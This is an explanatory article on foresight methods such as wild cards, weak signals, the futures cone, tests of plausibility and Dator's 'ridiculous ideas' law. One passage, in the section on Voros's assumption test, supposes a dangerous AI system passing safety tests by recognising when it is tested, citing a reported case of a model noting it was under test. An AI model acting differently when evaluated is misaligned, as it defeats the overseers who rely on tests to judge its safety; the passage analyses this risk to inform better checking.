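# Wild cards, weak signals and deliberately implausible scenarios in foresight

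## What wild cards, weak signals and implausible scenarios are

Wild cards, weak signals and deliberately implausible scenarios are tools of foresight, which is organised work on possible futures. Governments, companies and research bodies do this work to inform present decisions rather than to predict one outcome. They usually produce scenarios, each of which describes one possible future and usually the path that leads to it. People use all three tools to address the complaint that descriptions of the future tend to differ only slightly from the present. The tendency of scenario work to keep to futures that unfold gradually from present trends is called continuity bias.

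### What scenario assessments leave out

In *Excluded futures*, Raskin and Swart (2020) argued that the large scenario assessments that support international policy on climate, biodiversity and energy stay almost entirely within Conventional Worlds. This is one of three families of long-run futures defined by the Global Scenario Group, an international team of natural and social scientists formed in 1995. In Conventional Worlds, today's values and economic patterns persist and spread, steered by either markets or sustainability policy. In Barbarization, the crises of such a world run out of control and end in authoritarian rule or collapse. In Great Transitions, societies respond to the same crises by rebuilding their institutions and values. Even the climate studies that include very high greenhouse gas emissions stay within Conventional Worlds, because their models do not let the resulting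 damage affect the economies and populations that produce the emissions, so growth can continue despite severe warming.

Raskin and Swart named two causes. Decision-makers accept only a narrow range of outcomes, and analysts feel pressure to conform. Modellers also build continuity into their models by fitting the equations to gradual historical trends. A follow-up article, *Global Discontinuity* (2023), extends the list to four. Many analysts assume that shocks average out over the long run and leave smooth trends. Scientists are reluctant to make claims they cannot prove, although nobody can prove any scenario. Governments take part in many assessments, and the need for consensus among cautious officials limits what drafters may write. Lastly, smooth equations are tractable, and analysts lack workable methods for handling breaks. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United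 Nations body that assesses climate science, expressly excluded "outlying", "surprise" and "disaster" scenarios from its emissions scenarios of 2000.

These accounts come from insiders. Raskin and Swart both wrote for the Global Scenario Group, so they judge other people's work against their own scheme, and the four causes in *Global Discontinuity* are based on its authors' collective experience. The article also acknowledges, after two reviewers raised the point, that business and military planners may pay more attention to surprises.

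*The future shocks* (van Notten, Sleegers and van Asselt, 2005) compared how 22 scenario studies handled discontinuities, meaning changes that break a trend. Eleven did not address them at all, according to the summary in the European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009). *An updated scenario typology* (van Notten, Rotmans and colleagues, 2003) separates intuitive studies, which lean on group discussion and qualitative knowledge, from formal ones, which follow a fixed procedure and often rely on numbers. Ten of the eleven studies that included a discontinuity were intuitive. None of the model-based studies did, which fits what Raskin and Swart wrote about models. The count is small and two decades old, and since half the studies included a discontinuity, it supports only a tendency to leave them out.

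In 1999 the US Commission on National Security, whose main report warned of large terrorist attacks on the United States, reviewed 20 scenario studies of national security. According to the European Environment Agency, all of them tended to extrapolate current concerns.

The evidence that planners leave breaks out is stronger than the evidence that including them improves decisions. After the recession that began in 2008, many scenario analysts concluded that short-lived events would have little effect on long-term patterns, and for some quantities they may be right. The Agency reviewed 52 pieces of research on scenarios and found none that had thoroughly checked afterwards whether organisations that used scenarios ended up with more robust strategies.

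### The terms

A baker on a town's main street must decide whether to sign a ten-year lease. She writes two scenarios, or accounts of the street as it might be in ten years. In one, offices still fill the street with lunchtime customers, and in the other, the office workers all work from home. She then asks whether the lease makes sense in each. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, made the scenario a formal tool in the late 1950s, when they described states of the world in which a weapons system or a military strategy would have to perform. Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *Defining scenario*, concluded that people in the field agree on what the word means more than they claim to. One feature they identified is that scenarios come in sets, as meaningful alternatives to one another.

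Definitions differ on whether a scenario must be plausible. The European Environment Agency calls a scenario a "consistent and plausible picture of a possible future reality", whereas van Notten (2005), in *Writing on the Wall*, requires only coherent descriptions of alternative hypothetical futures. A future is plausible if people judge that it could happen, given the present understanding of how the world works. It need not be probable. The baker's landlord could plausibly sell the building next month, even if he very likely won't. An implausible scenario is therefore a contradiction in terms under the Agency's definition but permissible under van Notten's, where "implausible" describes people's current judgement rather than what can actually happen. The same is true of the stronger label "preposterous", which practitioners give to futures that people now judge ridiculous or impossible.

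A discontinuity is a change that breaks a trend or the rules of a system, so that extrapolation fails. If the council closes the street to cars and the baker's trade comes to depend on a new tram stop, her old sales figures become a poor basis for predicting future sales. A week of roadworks would not qualify, because *Global Discontinuity* reserves the word for significant shifts in structure and excludes disturbances after which a system returns to its former path. This distinction is hard to apply while an event is under way. The article treats COVID-19 as a discontinuity, but whether the pandemic meets the definition depends on how much stayed changed afterwards. Van Notten gives clearer examples, including the collapse of communism in Europe and the emergence of the internet, and warns that a run of recent shocks does not prove that discontinuities have become more frequent. *Global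 Discontinuity* lists climate change, financial collapse, nuclear conflict and artificial intelligence among the possible causes of future discontinuities.

A wild card is a possible event that people think is unlikely but that would have very large effects. For the baker, one would be a burst water main that floods the street and shuts it for a year. The term goes back to a 1992 report by three research institutes, and writers use it more loosely than this definition. The essay *Wild Cards* gives the stock-market crash of 1929 and the Depression after it as an example, though both had already happened. Hiltunen (2006), in *Was It a Wild Card or Just Our Blindness to Gradual Change?*, found that the examples in the literature do not always fit the usual definition, a surprising event with significant consequences. She divided them by speed into true wild cards and gradual changes. Her title's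 question is worth asking of any list of wild cards, because a slow change can surprise people who were not watching it.

A weak signal is an early, ambiguous piece of information that may point to a coming change. For example, two of the baker's regulars mention in the same week that their employer has stopped replacing people who leave. This may mean nothing, or it may be the first sign that the offices are emptying. The management scholar Igor Ansoff coined the term. Horizon scanning is the systematic search of many sources for such signals.

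"Black swan" is the writer Nassim Taleb's term for an event with major consequences that people did not expect and explain only afterwards. Suppose an insurance company employs half the baker's customers, and everyone in town considers it the safest employer there. If it failed overnight, within a month everyone would be able to say why it was bound to fail.

Required strangeness is a rule that makes participants in an exercise include an element they find absurd or improbable. When the baker's family plans, each member must contribute an idea that makes the others laugh, and the baker's son suggests a town in which nobody eats bread. Professional versions are meant to recover developments that the most common way of building scenarios can exclude. In that method, a team picks the two driving forces that seem most important and most uncertain, crosses them to make a grid, and writes a story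 for each of the four boxes. Postma and Liebl (2005), as summarised by the European Environment Agency, objected that this procedure tends to discard surprising or paradoxical developments as inconsistent. For instance, a street with more visitors and fewer customers looks like a contradiction until someone thinks of a parcel-collection point. They suggested deliberately adding seemingly paradoxical elements to test the assumptions that lead a team to judge two things incompatible.

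Teams that build a grid normally ask for the most extreme outcomes that are still plausible. A milder rule replaces "plausible" with "surprising". Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, ran a simulated exercise in which some participants had to give "surprising" values. They gave more extreme figures than participants asked for "plausible" or "probable" values, and those two groups did not differ significantly. However, a more extreme figure doesn't necessarily describe a different kind of future, and participants did not have to find their own answers absurd.

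Wild cards, weak signals and black swans are different kinds of thing, though writers often confuse them. A wild card is an event that somebody imagines, such as a pandemic that a planner lists before any outbreak. *Global Discontinuity* describes how Pedde and colleagues added two such events, a global pandemic and a collapse of the internet, to the standard scenarios of climate research, which otherwise run smoothly. A weak signal is something that somebody observes now, such as a report of a few unexplained cases of pneumonia. An event is a black swan for the people who failed to expect it, so it can be a black swan for one group and not for another. An order to close during a pandemic is a black swan for a restaurant chain that had never considered infection, but not for the planner who had listed the pandemic. Nobody can therefore list their own black swans, because an event that they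 have written down and taken seriously is no longer unexpected.

Imagined events and present observations can still inform each other. Someone who has thought about empty offices will interpret the two regulars' remarks differently. Mendonca, Cunha and colleagues (2004) therefore considered wild cards and weak signals together in *Wild cards, weak signals and organisational improvisation*, which proposed a "wild card management system" for organisations in turbulent environments.

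### The dispute

Strange scenarios may correct continuity bias by making planners consider disruptions they would otherwise leave out. Or they may replace one arbitrary picture of the future with another, since people can invent endless absurd scenarios and most of them will never matter.

Five views compete over what to do about this:

- Stay plausible: keep to futures that people can defend on present knowledge, and widen that range with care.
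- Be ridiculous on purpose: make participants voice ideas that sound absurd, because the ideas that sound sensible come from the present.
- List and scan: catalogue wild cards, rank them, and watch for weak signals that one of them is on its way.
- Prepare without imagining: accept that nobody can name the decisive surprises, and build organisations that can take a blow from any direction.
- Derive the strange from reasons: argue or model forward from known facts, and accept a strange future only where the reasoning leads to one.

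Much of the disagreement is about whether a strange scenario has to be grounded. A scenario is grounded when someone can state a causal path from known facts to it and other people can check that path. The flooded street is grounded because people can check the water main's age, the water company's records of bursts and the street's position at the bottom of a hill, and an engineer could say which step looks doubtful. The town where nobody eats bread is not grounded as it stands. The family could try to ground it by asking what must happen for this unlikely future to come about, which is the question Postma and Liebl recommended for wild cards. They might find no path, in which case the idea stays a joke. Or they might think of a cheap drug that takes away the appetite for starch, and then people could check whether such a drug exists, what it costs and how many people would take it.

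A grounded scenario can still sound implausible, because plausibility is a judgement that people make. People may laugh at a future with a well-documented causal path, yet find another plausible when nobody has explained how it would come about. A causal path also does not make a scenario probable. If a path has six steps, and each has an even chance of happening once the step before it has happened, the whole path has a 1 in 64 chance of happening.

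## The futures cone and the case for staying plausible

The futures cone is a diagram that sorts imagined futures by how believable people find them. Its tip represents the present, and it widens with time. The future projected from today's trends runs along the centre, and wider classes of futures surround it, extending to those that people judge ridiculous. Facilitators use the diagram to get a group to think further from the centre, but people who want scenarios to stay plausible can also use one of its boundaries as a limit.

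### How the cone developed

The classes of futures shown in the futures cone are older than the cone itself. *The Futures Cone, use and history* (Voros, 2017) traces them to a 1978 article by N. Henchey, which divided futures into possible, plausible, probable and preferable ones. In 1990 Charles Taylor, writing for the US Army War College, drew a "cone of plausibility" that enclosed the futures he considered plausible over a stated period, with a second cone reaching back into the past. Trevor Hancock and Clement Bezold used a cone to show Henchey's four classes in a 1994 article in a health-care journal. Joseph Voros, then a foresight analyst at Swinburne University in Australia, began adapting the cone in 2000 and learned of Taylor's version only some years later.

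The earlier cone ended at the possible. Voros thought this too narrow because it left no place for ideas that some people refused, at times vehemently, even to consider. He therefore added an outer class, the preposterous, and named its border with the possible the Clarke-Dator Boundary, after the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke and the futurist James Dator. Clarke thought that people could find the limits of the possible only by going past them, and Dator holds that useful ideas about the future should appear ridiculous.

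The table gives Voros's definitions, with examples from the street where the baker has her shop.

| Class | Voros's definition | On the baker's street |
|---|---|---|
| Projected | The single future that results if the past simply continues | Lunchtime sales keep growing at last year's rate |
| Probable | Likely to happen, usually judging by current trends | Rents rise along with those in the rest of the town |
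| Plausible | Could happen, on the present understanding of how the world works | The office workers all work from home |
| Possible | Might happen, given knowledge that nobody has yet | A kitchen machine makes fresh bread out of air and water |
| Preposterous | Ridiculous, impossible or never going to happen | Nobody in town eats bread |
| Potential | Everything beyond the present moment, including what nobody can imagine | Nobody can give an example of the unimagined part |
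| Preferable | Ought to happen | The street has no cars, if that is what the baker wants |

Preferable futures can lie anywhere from the projected to the preposterous, and wild cards can also belong to several classes. Voros once included another class, the "predicted" future that somebody claims will happen, but dropped it because it made people less open to other possibilities.

Voros describes the classes as nested sets, so that a projected future is also probable and plausible. The preposterous doesn't fit this nesting, since nobody can consistently judge the same future both likely and ridiculous, and it makes more sense to treat it as a ring around the possible. In a workshop, Voros would start from the projected future and move outwards, changing the question as he goes. Asking what will probably happen in the next twelve months produces a tamer discussion than asking "what preposterously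 'impossible' things might happen?"

Voros, too, treats the labels as present judgements, so an idea can change class without itself changing. His standard example is the 1969 Moon landing, which passed through most of the classes from preposterous to projected before it happened.

Artificial intelligence offers a faster case. In July 2025 an AI system built by Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students, and the contest's coordinators graded its answers at gold-medal level. Five years earlier, the best language models often failed to multiply two two-digit numbers correctly. A forecaster could reasonably have classed the Olympiad result as merely possible then, because it seemed to need methods that nobody had demonstrated. But contest problems have known answers, so the plausibility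 of a future in which AI systems do all of a mathematician's work, including choosing the problems, has to be judged separately.

### What the drawing gets wrong

The cone's shape implies that possibilities multiply with distance from the present. The University of Turku's *Time and Possibility* disputes this on two grounds. It argues that plausible futures should become rarer the further ahead people look, because people have fewer credible assumptions from which to derive them. A physicist may be able to say that a new particle collider is plausible within a few decades but have no plausible account of what comes after it. On this view, the inner classes should each shrink and end at different distances instead of widening together. The number of things that can really happen need not grow either. If every path from the present leads to a nuclear or climatic catastrophe, the cone narrows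 almost to a line.

The first objection is stronger against how people read the diagram than against Voros's definitions, which don't mention distance. It still matters in practice, because if a team fixes a date fifty years away and then asks for plausible futures, there may be none. The team should first decide how much plausibility it needs, then work out how far ahead it can look with that requirement.

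Voros compares the cone to a car headlight, bright in the centre and dim at the edge. In a comment beneath his account, a reader named John Verdon raised a different problem. He replied that a headlight shines straight ahead even when the road bends. Change can build up gradually and then transform a system, as cooling does when water turns to ice, and a cone drawn around today's direction may then point the wrong way. In terms of continuity bias, the cone privileges the projected future by placing it at the centre, and people measure every other future by its distance from that one. Utrecht University's *Around the future in eighty worlds* treats the cone as one possible shape for the future, alongside branching and circular ones.

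A drawing also cannot show what nobody can conceive. Voros concedes this and places unimagined futures in the darkness outside the cone. Virmajoki (2022) argues in *Limits of conceivability in the study of the future* that this region may hold much of what matters. He starts from the philosopher Kyle Stanford's study of the history of science. Stanford observed that scientists have repeatedly accepted the one or two theories they could think of, and later scientists have then produced a radically different theory that the same evidence would have supported equally well. For example, Aristotle's followers had evidence that fitted Newton's mechanics, but none of them could have proposed that theory. Stanford concluded that today's scientific theories probably have rivals that nobody can yet conceive.

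Virmajoki extends the argument to futures work. A team could have all the facts that support a certain future and still lack the concepts to describe it. More imagination of the ordinary kind might not help, because present knowledge shapes the alternatives people invent. The argument rests on a pattern in past science, and Virmajoki treats its evidence as fallible. It also does not establish how many inconceivable futures would matter to a decision within, say, ten years. But if it is right, both a plausible set of scenarios and a deliberately absurd one cover fewer possible futures than their creators think.

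### Why planners stay plausible

Planners who reject strange scenarios can accept all of this and still object that a scenario is useful only if it changes a decision, and that decision-makers ignore what they do not believe. The field's best-known success fits this view. In the 1970s, planners at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell wrote scenarios in which oil supplies ran short. Derbyshire recounts in *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning* that the company took the scenarios seriously, prepared for a crisis and cut its refining capacity, which gave it an advantage over rivals left with too much.

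Shell's planners deliberately attached no probabilities to their scenarios. Michael Jefferson, who was Shell's chief economist, explained that the numbers distracted people from the stories and discouraged them from examining futures that seemed unlikely but could do great damage. At Shell, then, plausibility was a way to get executives to consider a wider range of futures than a forecast would have.

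The Shell case is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Much of the account comes from people who worked there, and nobody gave similar executives an implausible scenario pointing to the same danger for comparison. Schmidt-Scheele (2020), in *'Plausible' energy scenarios*, noted that people widely assume plausibility makes scenarios effective, although little is known about it.

In *(Im)Plausibility2*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann makes a better argument, that plausibility disciplines what people claim. One example is the proposition that in a world where one can read minds, it would be plausible for the police to arrest people before they commit a crime. This sounds reasonable because all the difficulty is in the opening clause. Once someone grants the mind-reading, the rest follows, and people can discuss the ethics of early arrest for years without asking whether mind-reading is possible.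 Nordmann finds the same construction in more respectable claims, such as forecasts that many genetic diseases will be curable once scientists can control gene expression with atomic precision.

Nordmann calls such claims "plausibility squared" because they combine a judgement about whether something would be plausible in the imagined world with a second judgement about whether that world could plausibly follow the present one. People who insist on plausibility make the second judgement explicit and place the burden of proof on whoever makes the claim. When experts study the risks of reflecting sunlight away from the Earth to cool it, they imply that somebody might do it, and Nordmann holds that they should have to defend that claim.

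Nordmann's other argument is that meeting time is limited, so a ministry that spends it on remote speculation has less for nearer concerns. He does not accept that a large enough catastrophe makes up for a tiny probability. His example is the fear that experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. He considers this implausible and unworthy of sustained discussion. The example supports his argument less than it seems to, because CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, had physicists examine the danger and published their reasoning. A short, competent examination can show that a strange scenario deserves no more time.

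Nordmann's argument also counts against the ordinary scenario work that planners may quote him to defend. He doubts that foresight methods can settle any dispute about what is plausible in a transformed future world, however sober the scenario. He would rather advisers diagnose present problems and debate alternative worlds as ideals, without claiming that any of them is coming. He thinks advisers who give clients pictures of the future lend scientific authority to popular fantasies and encourage the illusion that people can design the consequences of technology. His objection would apply to a plausible scenario about artificial intelligence in 2040 almost as surely as to an absurd one.

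Other defenders need not choose between plausibility and probability as sharply as Shell did. In *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, Ramírez and Selin (2014) argued that some of the field's entrenched distinctions are unproductive and tentatively proposed ways to move past them. They found three cultural divides behind the disagreement: between qualitative and quantitative work, between people who try to approximate prediction and people who think it impossible, and between people who see scenario planning as an art and people who see it as a science. A planner's position on plausibility may therefore depend more on training than on evidence about which approach works.

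### Ways of judging plausibility

Plausibility can constrain scenario writers only if there is a way to assess it other than by taking a vote. *Understanding "plausibility"* (Urueña, 2019) notes that writers present plausibility as a necessary criterion for scenarios without agreeing on what it means or how to apply it. *Plausibility indications in future scenarios* (Wiek, Keeler and colleagues, 2013) calls a scenario sufficiently plausible when it has enough evidence for people to consider it "occurrable". This requires more than a good story, but not an estimate of probability. The paper develops a set of indications for checking plausibility and illustrates them with scenarios for the city of Phoenix, Arizona.

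Nordmann offers a series of tests, each harder to pass than the one before. A future is logically possible if it involves no contradiction, which rules out a circle with corners but allows a perpetual-motion machine. It is physically possible if it breaks no law of nature, which rules out the machine but, in his view, allows time travel. It is technically possible if it is also compatible with conditions on the planet and within the limits of human capability. It is feasible if it also doesn't defeat its own purpose and fits the money, law, infrastructure and social attitudes of a particular world. By this standard, a hydrogen economy is not feasible while producing the hydrogen takes more energy than people can get from it.

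Nordmann asks about plausibility only after these tests. A feasible future is plausible if people can imagine it without much effort and would not be very surprised if it came about. Public transport by horse-drawn bus is feasible, since cities had it in the nineteenth century, but it is not plausible in a modern city. People tend to disagree most about feasibility, because they differ over how many present constraints they may relax. An enthusiast, for example, will say that a technology is feasible apart from a few technical problems and a change in the law.

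Derbyshire proposes the economist G. L. S. Shackle's theory of decision, which is based on surprise, as a foundation for scenario planning. Shackle asks decision-makers to imagine that an outcome has occurred while they still see the world as they see it today, and to say how surprised they would be. Their answers range from no surprise, for an outcome that seems perfectly possible, to complete astonishment, for one that seems impossible. To reach an answer, they look for barriers to the outcome and for enablers that would help it happen. If they find a barrier that nothing could remove, which Shackle called a fatal flaw, they dismiss the outcome.

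Unlike probabilities, scores on this scale can stay the same when somebody thinks of a new outcome. Suppose a team gives three outcomes probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and a colleague then proposes a fourth that deserves 10%. The total must stay at 100%, so the team has to lower at least one of the first three, even if it has learned nothing new about them. On a surprise scale from 0 to 10, the team could score the first three outcomes 0, 2 and 5, then score the fourth 7 without changing the others. In Shackle's view, adding a "something else" category to the probabilities does not solve the problem, because the team must still revise its figures whenever someone identifies a specific possibility within that category. The independence of surprise scores is also a weakness, because a team can call twenty incompatible futures unsurprising and be no closer to knowing which to prepare for.

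Shackle dealt with that weakness by combining surprise with what is at stake. The baker can sign the ten-year lease or rent by the year. She imagines several outcomes for each choice, scores how surprising each would be, and estimates what she would gain or lose. For each choice, she then picks the good outcome and the bad outcome that most hold her attention, given both surprise and stakes. If she signs, the good one is that the offices stay full, and the bad one is that they empty and she is left paying for a shop with no customers. The town giving up bread would cost her just as much, but it would surprise her so much that she disregards it. She does the same for renting by the year, where the bad outcome might be that the landlord gives the shop to somebody else. Then she compares the two pairs and chooses according to how much uncertainty she can tolerate.

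Shackle intended this for what he called crucial decisions, which can never be repeated under the same conditions because making them changes those conditions. The baker cannot sign the same lease a hundred times and count the results, the way a lottery operator can learn from thousands of draws.

The search for barriers has no natural end, because every barrier has barriers and enablers of its own. Two teams can also reach the same rating from different amounts of knowledge. Derbyshire, Feduzi and Runde illustrate this in *Borrowing from Keynes' A Treatise on Probability* with a woman who bets on tennis. She gives each player in one match an even chance because she has studied both and finds them equal, and she does the same in another match because she has never heard of either. The economist John Maynard Keynes called the amount of knowledge behind a probability the weight of the evidence.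 Derbyshire and colleagues propose using it to rank the driving forces in a scenario exercise. Reporting it beside a plausibility rating would be just as useful, since "not surprising" may mean that a team has looked hard for barriers or that it has not looked.

### A strange scenario put through the tests

Suppose a city council's planning team receives a scenario set in 2036. The city's largest private employer is a delivery company whose managers are all AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal over many steps without waiting for instructions. Thousands of people carry the parcels, and the agents make every decision about hiring, pay and dismissal. The scenario sounds odd because most people expect such programs to eliminate jobs rather than manage workers.

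The scenario passes two of Nordmann's tests, since it contains no contradiction and breaks no law of nature. Technical possibility is harder to establish. Software already assigns orders to couriers and tracks how quickly they deliver, but running a firm also means keeping customers, borrowing money and recovering from mistakes over several years. Feasibility depends on details that the scenario leaves out. Where company law requires a human director to sign the accounts, either the law would have to change or the company would need a director who approves whatever the agents propose. The agents would also have to save the company more money than their mistakes cost.

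The scenario is also a case of plausibility squared. If AI agents can manage whole firms cheaply, and delivery still needs human hands, it is easy to believe that one such firm would grow large. But that does not show that agents will be able to manage whole firms. Nordmann recommends two ways of avoiding this problem. The council can treat the company as a thought experiment and ask whether it would want such an employer, without claiming that one is coming. Or it can cut the scenario down to a direct extension of what exists, which it can debate on present evidence. An example is a delivery firm in which software decides all shifts and dismissals while human managers deal with the bank.

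Wiek and colleagues' standard splits the story in a similar way. Evidence from existing dispatch software supports the part about shifts, and the council could look for cases of automated dismissal to support the next part. For a company that runs itself for years, the council would need something closer to a trial, perhaps a small shop that agents had kept solvent through a bad season. The team can label each element as supported or unsupported, which is more informative than a single verdict on the whole story.

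Asking Shackle's question helps identify the barriers. Banks might refuse to lend, insurers to provide cover, and couriers to work for a manager they cannot meet. The enablers include cheap software, investors who can take the place of banks, and couriers who already receive most of their instructions from an app. None of the barriers rules out the scenario, since each depends on choices people could change. A team might reasonably score its surprise at 6 or 7 out of 10 for the full scenario and 2 for the reduced one. The list matters more than the scores, because a councillor who disagrees now has to say which barrier the others have underrated.

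After the exercise, the full scenario is still strange, and one identifiable step in it is ungrounded, but the scenario has some value to a council drafting rules on dismissal. If the team had applied a strict rule of plausibility, it would have discarded the scenario before anyone found that step.

### Whether plausible only means familiar

Critics reply that in practice people don't apply any such tests, but call a future plausible when it agrees with what they and their colleagues already assume. Some defenders of plausibility come close to admitting this. Rosello (2022) considers the concept essential to foresight, yet *Plausibility in Volatile Times and the Role of Futures Scenarios* describes it as something like credibility and "a sense of normalcy". Shackle's question also depends on current assumptions by design, since it measures how far an outcome departs from the way people see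 the world now.

The experiment by Derbyshire and colleagues provides data on this criticism. They recruited 264 graduates online, told them that the median British house cost £264,244 in August 2021, and asked for a high and a low figure for a year later. People asked for "probable" values left an average gap of £66,000 to £85,000 between the two figures, depending on how complex a diagram of causes they had seen. The gap was £83,000 to £100,000 for "plausible" values and £174,000 to £213,000 for "surprising" ones. The difference between probable and plausible was small but statistically significant in a one-sided test. For a question about deaths from COVID-19, the researchers found no significant difference between the two words.

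Afterwards the participants rated statements about the word they had worked with. In the "plausible" group, ratings for having a coherent chain of causes, following from a compelling story and facing no obstacles tended to go together, separately from ratings for being likely. So these people had a distinct idea of plausibility, close to the one its defenders recommend, but this was evidently not enough to stretch their estimates, which were still close to those of the group that had to think about probability.

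A defender of plausibility can fairly reply that the participants were not experts and worked alone for about twenty minutes, without the argument that takes place in a workshop over several days. A group that had to list barriers and enablers might well separate the plausible from the probable. Derbyshire and colleagues acknowledge these limits, but they also cite research in which participants in real scenario planning judged plausibility by what had happened before.

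Formal checks can build in the same preference. The Integrated Assessment Modeling Consortium (IAMC), whose members build the models behind many climate scenarios, publishes criteria for evaluating such scenarios. One set compares a scenario with historical data, and a scenario that gets the past wrong should fail. Another set assesses feasibility, partly by checking whether the scenario agrees with near-term trends. That is a sensible way to catch errors in a model of gradual change, but it would flag a scenario about a discontinuity for the break from trend that the scenario is meant to describe.

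Virmajoki gives a historical example of experts misjudging what was plausible. Near the end of the nineteenth century, some physicists thought their subject could improve only piece by piece, without fundamental change. Relativity and quantum theory followed within a few decades. Virmajoki also describes sceptics who demand that anyone claiming science could have taken a different form either produce the alternative or stop talking about it. Applied to the future, this demand would mean that nobody could show a future is possible without bringing it about. Planners rarely ask for that much, but a committee can always ask for more evidence when an idea makes it uncomfortable.

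The physicists are an example chosen with hindsight. Nobody has counted the ideas that experts of the same period called implausible and that came to nothing, but there must have been many. The case shows that a judgement of plausibility can be badly wrong, but not how often such judgements fail.

The criticism weakens some arguments for plausibility more than others. If decision-makers believe only what resembles the present, believable scenarios secure their attention by leaving out what they most need to hear. The argument about causal claims still holds, because it does not depend on anyone's sense of what is normal. A chair can require anyone who calls a scenario implausible to name the step that fails. If the objection to the AI-run delivery company is that no bank would lend to it, somebody can check with a bank. But the rule can only help once someone proposes a scenario, and participants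 may keep one to themselves if they expect colleagues to laugh.

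## The case for deliberately ridiculous ideas

People who fear being laughed at may speak more freely when the rules of a workshop require them to say something ridiculous. Advocates of deliberately ridiculous ideas also think that a group that wants to learn anything new about the future should expect new ideas to seem absurd at first.

### Dator's second law

Dator (1995), in *What Futures Studies Is, and Is Not*, condensed his teaching into three "Laws of the Future", a name he meant partly as a joke. The first is that nobody can predict the future, because it does not exist, though people can forecast several alternative futures and work towards one they prefer. The second is "Any useful idea about the futures should appear to be ridiculous." The third is Marshall McLuhan's remark that people shape their tools and their tools then shape them.

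Dator attached four corollaries to the second law. New technologies permit new behaviour and values, which clash with beliefs formed around older technologies, so much of what will be typical of the future at first seems obscene, impossible, stupid or like science fiction, then becomes familiar and eventually normal. For the same reason, the future that the public or professionals consider most likely is often one of the least likely. Futurists who want to be useful should expect people to ridicule them and reject their ideas at first, though Dator concedes that some ideas may deserve it. Decision-makers and the public should expect useful information about the future to be unconventional and often shocking, but futurists have the added burden of making "the initially-ridiculous idea plausible and actionable" by gathering evidence for it and writing alternative scenarios of how it might develop.

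Dator therefore wants plausibility too, but as a result of the work, whereas planners who stay plausible require it before they start.

His claim about the most likely future is only half right, because the expected future can be unlikely and still be more likely than any single strange one. Suppose a forecast assumes that ten trends will all continue, and each independently has an 80% chance of doing so. The chance that all ten continue is about 11%, so the forecast will probably fail. But a rival forecast in which one particular trend breaks and the other nine continue has less than a 3% chance of being right.

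Dator prefers strange ideas because of his view of what drives change. In *Futures studies as applied knowledge*, Dator (1996) distinguished trends that continue from the past, cycles that people alive today have not experienced, and "emerging issues", which are barely visible now and have no past. He thought emerging issues came largely from new technologies and argued that they would matter most over the following thirty years and beyond. If so, personal experience is a poor guide, and an idea may seem absurd only because nobody remembers anything like it.

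### Why the law does not work in reverse

Even if every useful idea about the future looks ridiculous, as Dator's law holds, most ridiculous ideas may be useless. Suppose people propose 1,000 ideas, of which 10 are useful, and all 10 look ridiculous, as do 490 of the useless ones. Someone who picks a ridiculous idea at random has a 1 in 50 chance of getting a useful one. That is double the 1 in 100 chance of someone who picks from all 1,000, but still low. The law is also too strong, because some useful ideas about the future don't look ridiculous, such as planning a town's schools from the number of babies already born.

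Sorting the good ideas from the bad ones takes a separate kind of knowledge. In *Not even wrong*, Evans compares two flying machines that were of little practical use when they were new. Nothing stopped the Wright brothers' aeroplane from getting much better, and six years after its first flight, Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel. The Rocket Belt, worn on the back, flew for 21 seconds and burned almost a litre of fuel per second, so a half-hour flight would have required the pilot to carry almost two tonnes of fuel. Evans notes that people knew this in 1962, so the comparison does not depend on hindsight.

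Even a well-reasoned forecast can be wrong, as one of Dator's own shows. In his 1996 essay he wrote that he did not expect campus-based higher education "to survive even the 1990s, and certainly not much beyond". He argued that electronic networks would bring knowledge cheaply to people wherever they lived, and that indebted governments could not keep paying for such labour-intensive teaching. Networks did become cheap, but students still go to campuses. A sceptic at the time could have asked what else a campus provides, such as the company of other students or a degree that employers trust.

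### Voros's assumption test

Voros uses the feeling of absurdity to find out what people take for granted. In *On examining Preposterous! futures*, a post on his blog The Voroscope, he observes that people usually judge a future impossible because it contradicts an assumption they have not stated. His test is to name a future that people say will never happen, find the assumption it contradicts, and check whether that assumption still holds.

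Suppose someone proposes that by 2035 a dangerous AI system will pass every safety test because it can tell when inspectors are testing it. An official who has spent her career certifying lifts calls this impossible. When asked why, she says that a machine behaves the same way whether or not anyone is inspecting it. That assumption has already failed for cars. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised laboratory emissions tests and cut pollution properly only during them.

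The narrower assumption the official could fall back on, that a machine does this only if an engineer writes the instructions, is also doubtful, at least for recognising a test. Developers train language models on examples rather than writing their behaviour line by line. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said during a test that it thought somebody was testing it. These facts don't settle whether a system would then hide something dangerous.

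She still doesn't know how probable the original scenario is, but she now has the practical question of how much a passed test proves when the system may have recognised it as a test. She might decide to add unannounced checks or to monitor systems after release.

The test works best on assumptions that are already false. In the 1830s the philosopher Auguste Comte maintained that nobody would ever learn what the stars are made of. He was assuming that chemists need a sample. If a friend had asked him whether that still held, he could honestly have said yes, because chemists learned to identify elements in starlight with the spectroscope only a generation later. In a passage republished by the website Fabius Maximus (2017), Clarke took Comte's claim as a warning that a scientific breakthrough can make easy what no existing or foreseeable technique can do. Clarke thought that nobody in Comte's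 position could have imagined the spectroscope. Comte could still have learned from the friend's question that his "never" depended on the limits of a technique and not on a law of nature.

### Futures Literacy Laboratories

Voros starts from a future that somebody already finds absurd. Participants in a Futures Literacy Laboratory have to describe daily life in such a future. UNESCO developed these workshops in a project led by Riel Miller. In *Transforming the Future*, Miller defines futures literacy as a set of skills for deciding why and how to use one's imagination to bring the non-existent future into the present. In *Futures Literacy Laboratories in practice*, he calls the workshops' three phases reveal, reframe and rethink.

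In the first phase, small groups describe their topic in a particular future year, once as they expect it to be and once as they hope it will be. Usually each person silently writes down three or four points and then shares them. The group adds detail by discussing what people commonly say about the topic, the systems behind it, the people involved and the metaphors they use. The purpose is to bring out the assumptions behind the descriptions, so the facilitator doesn't look for agreement.

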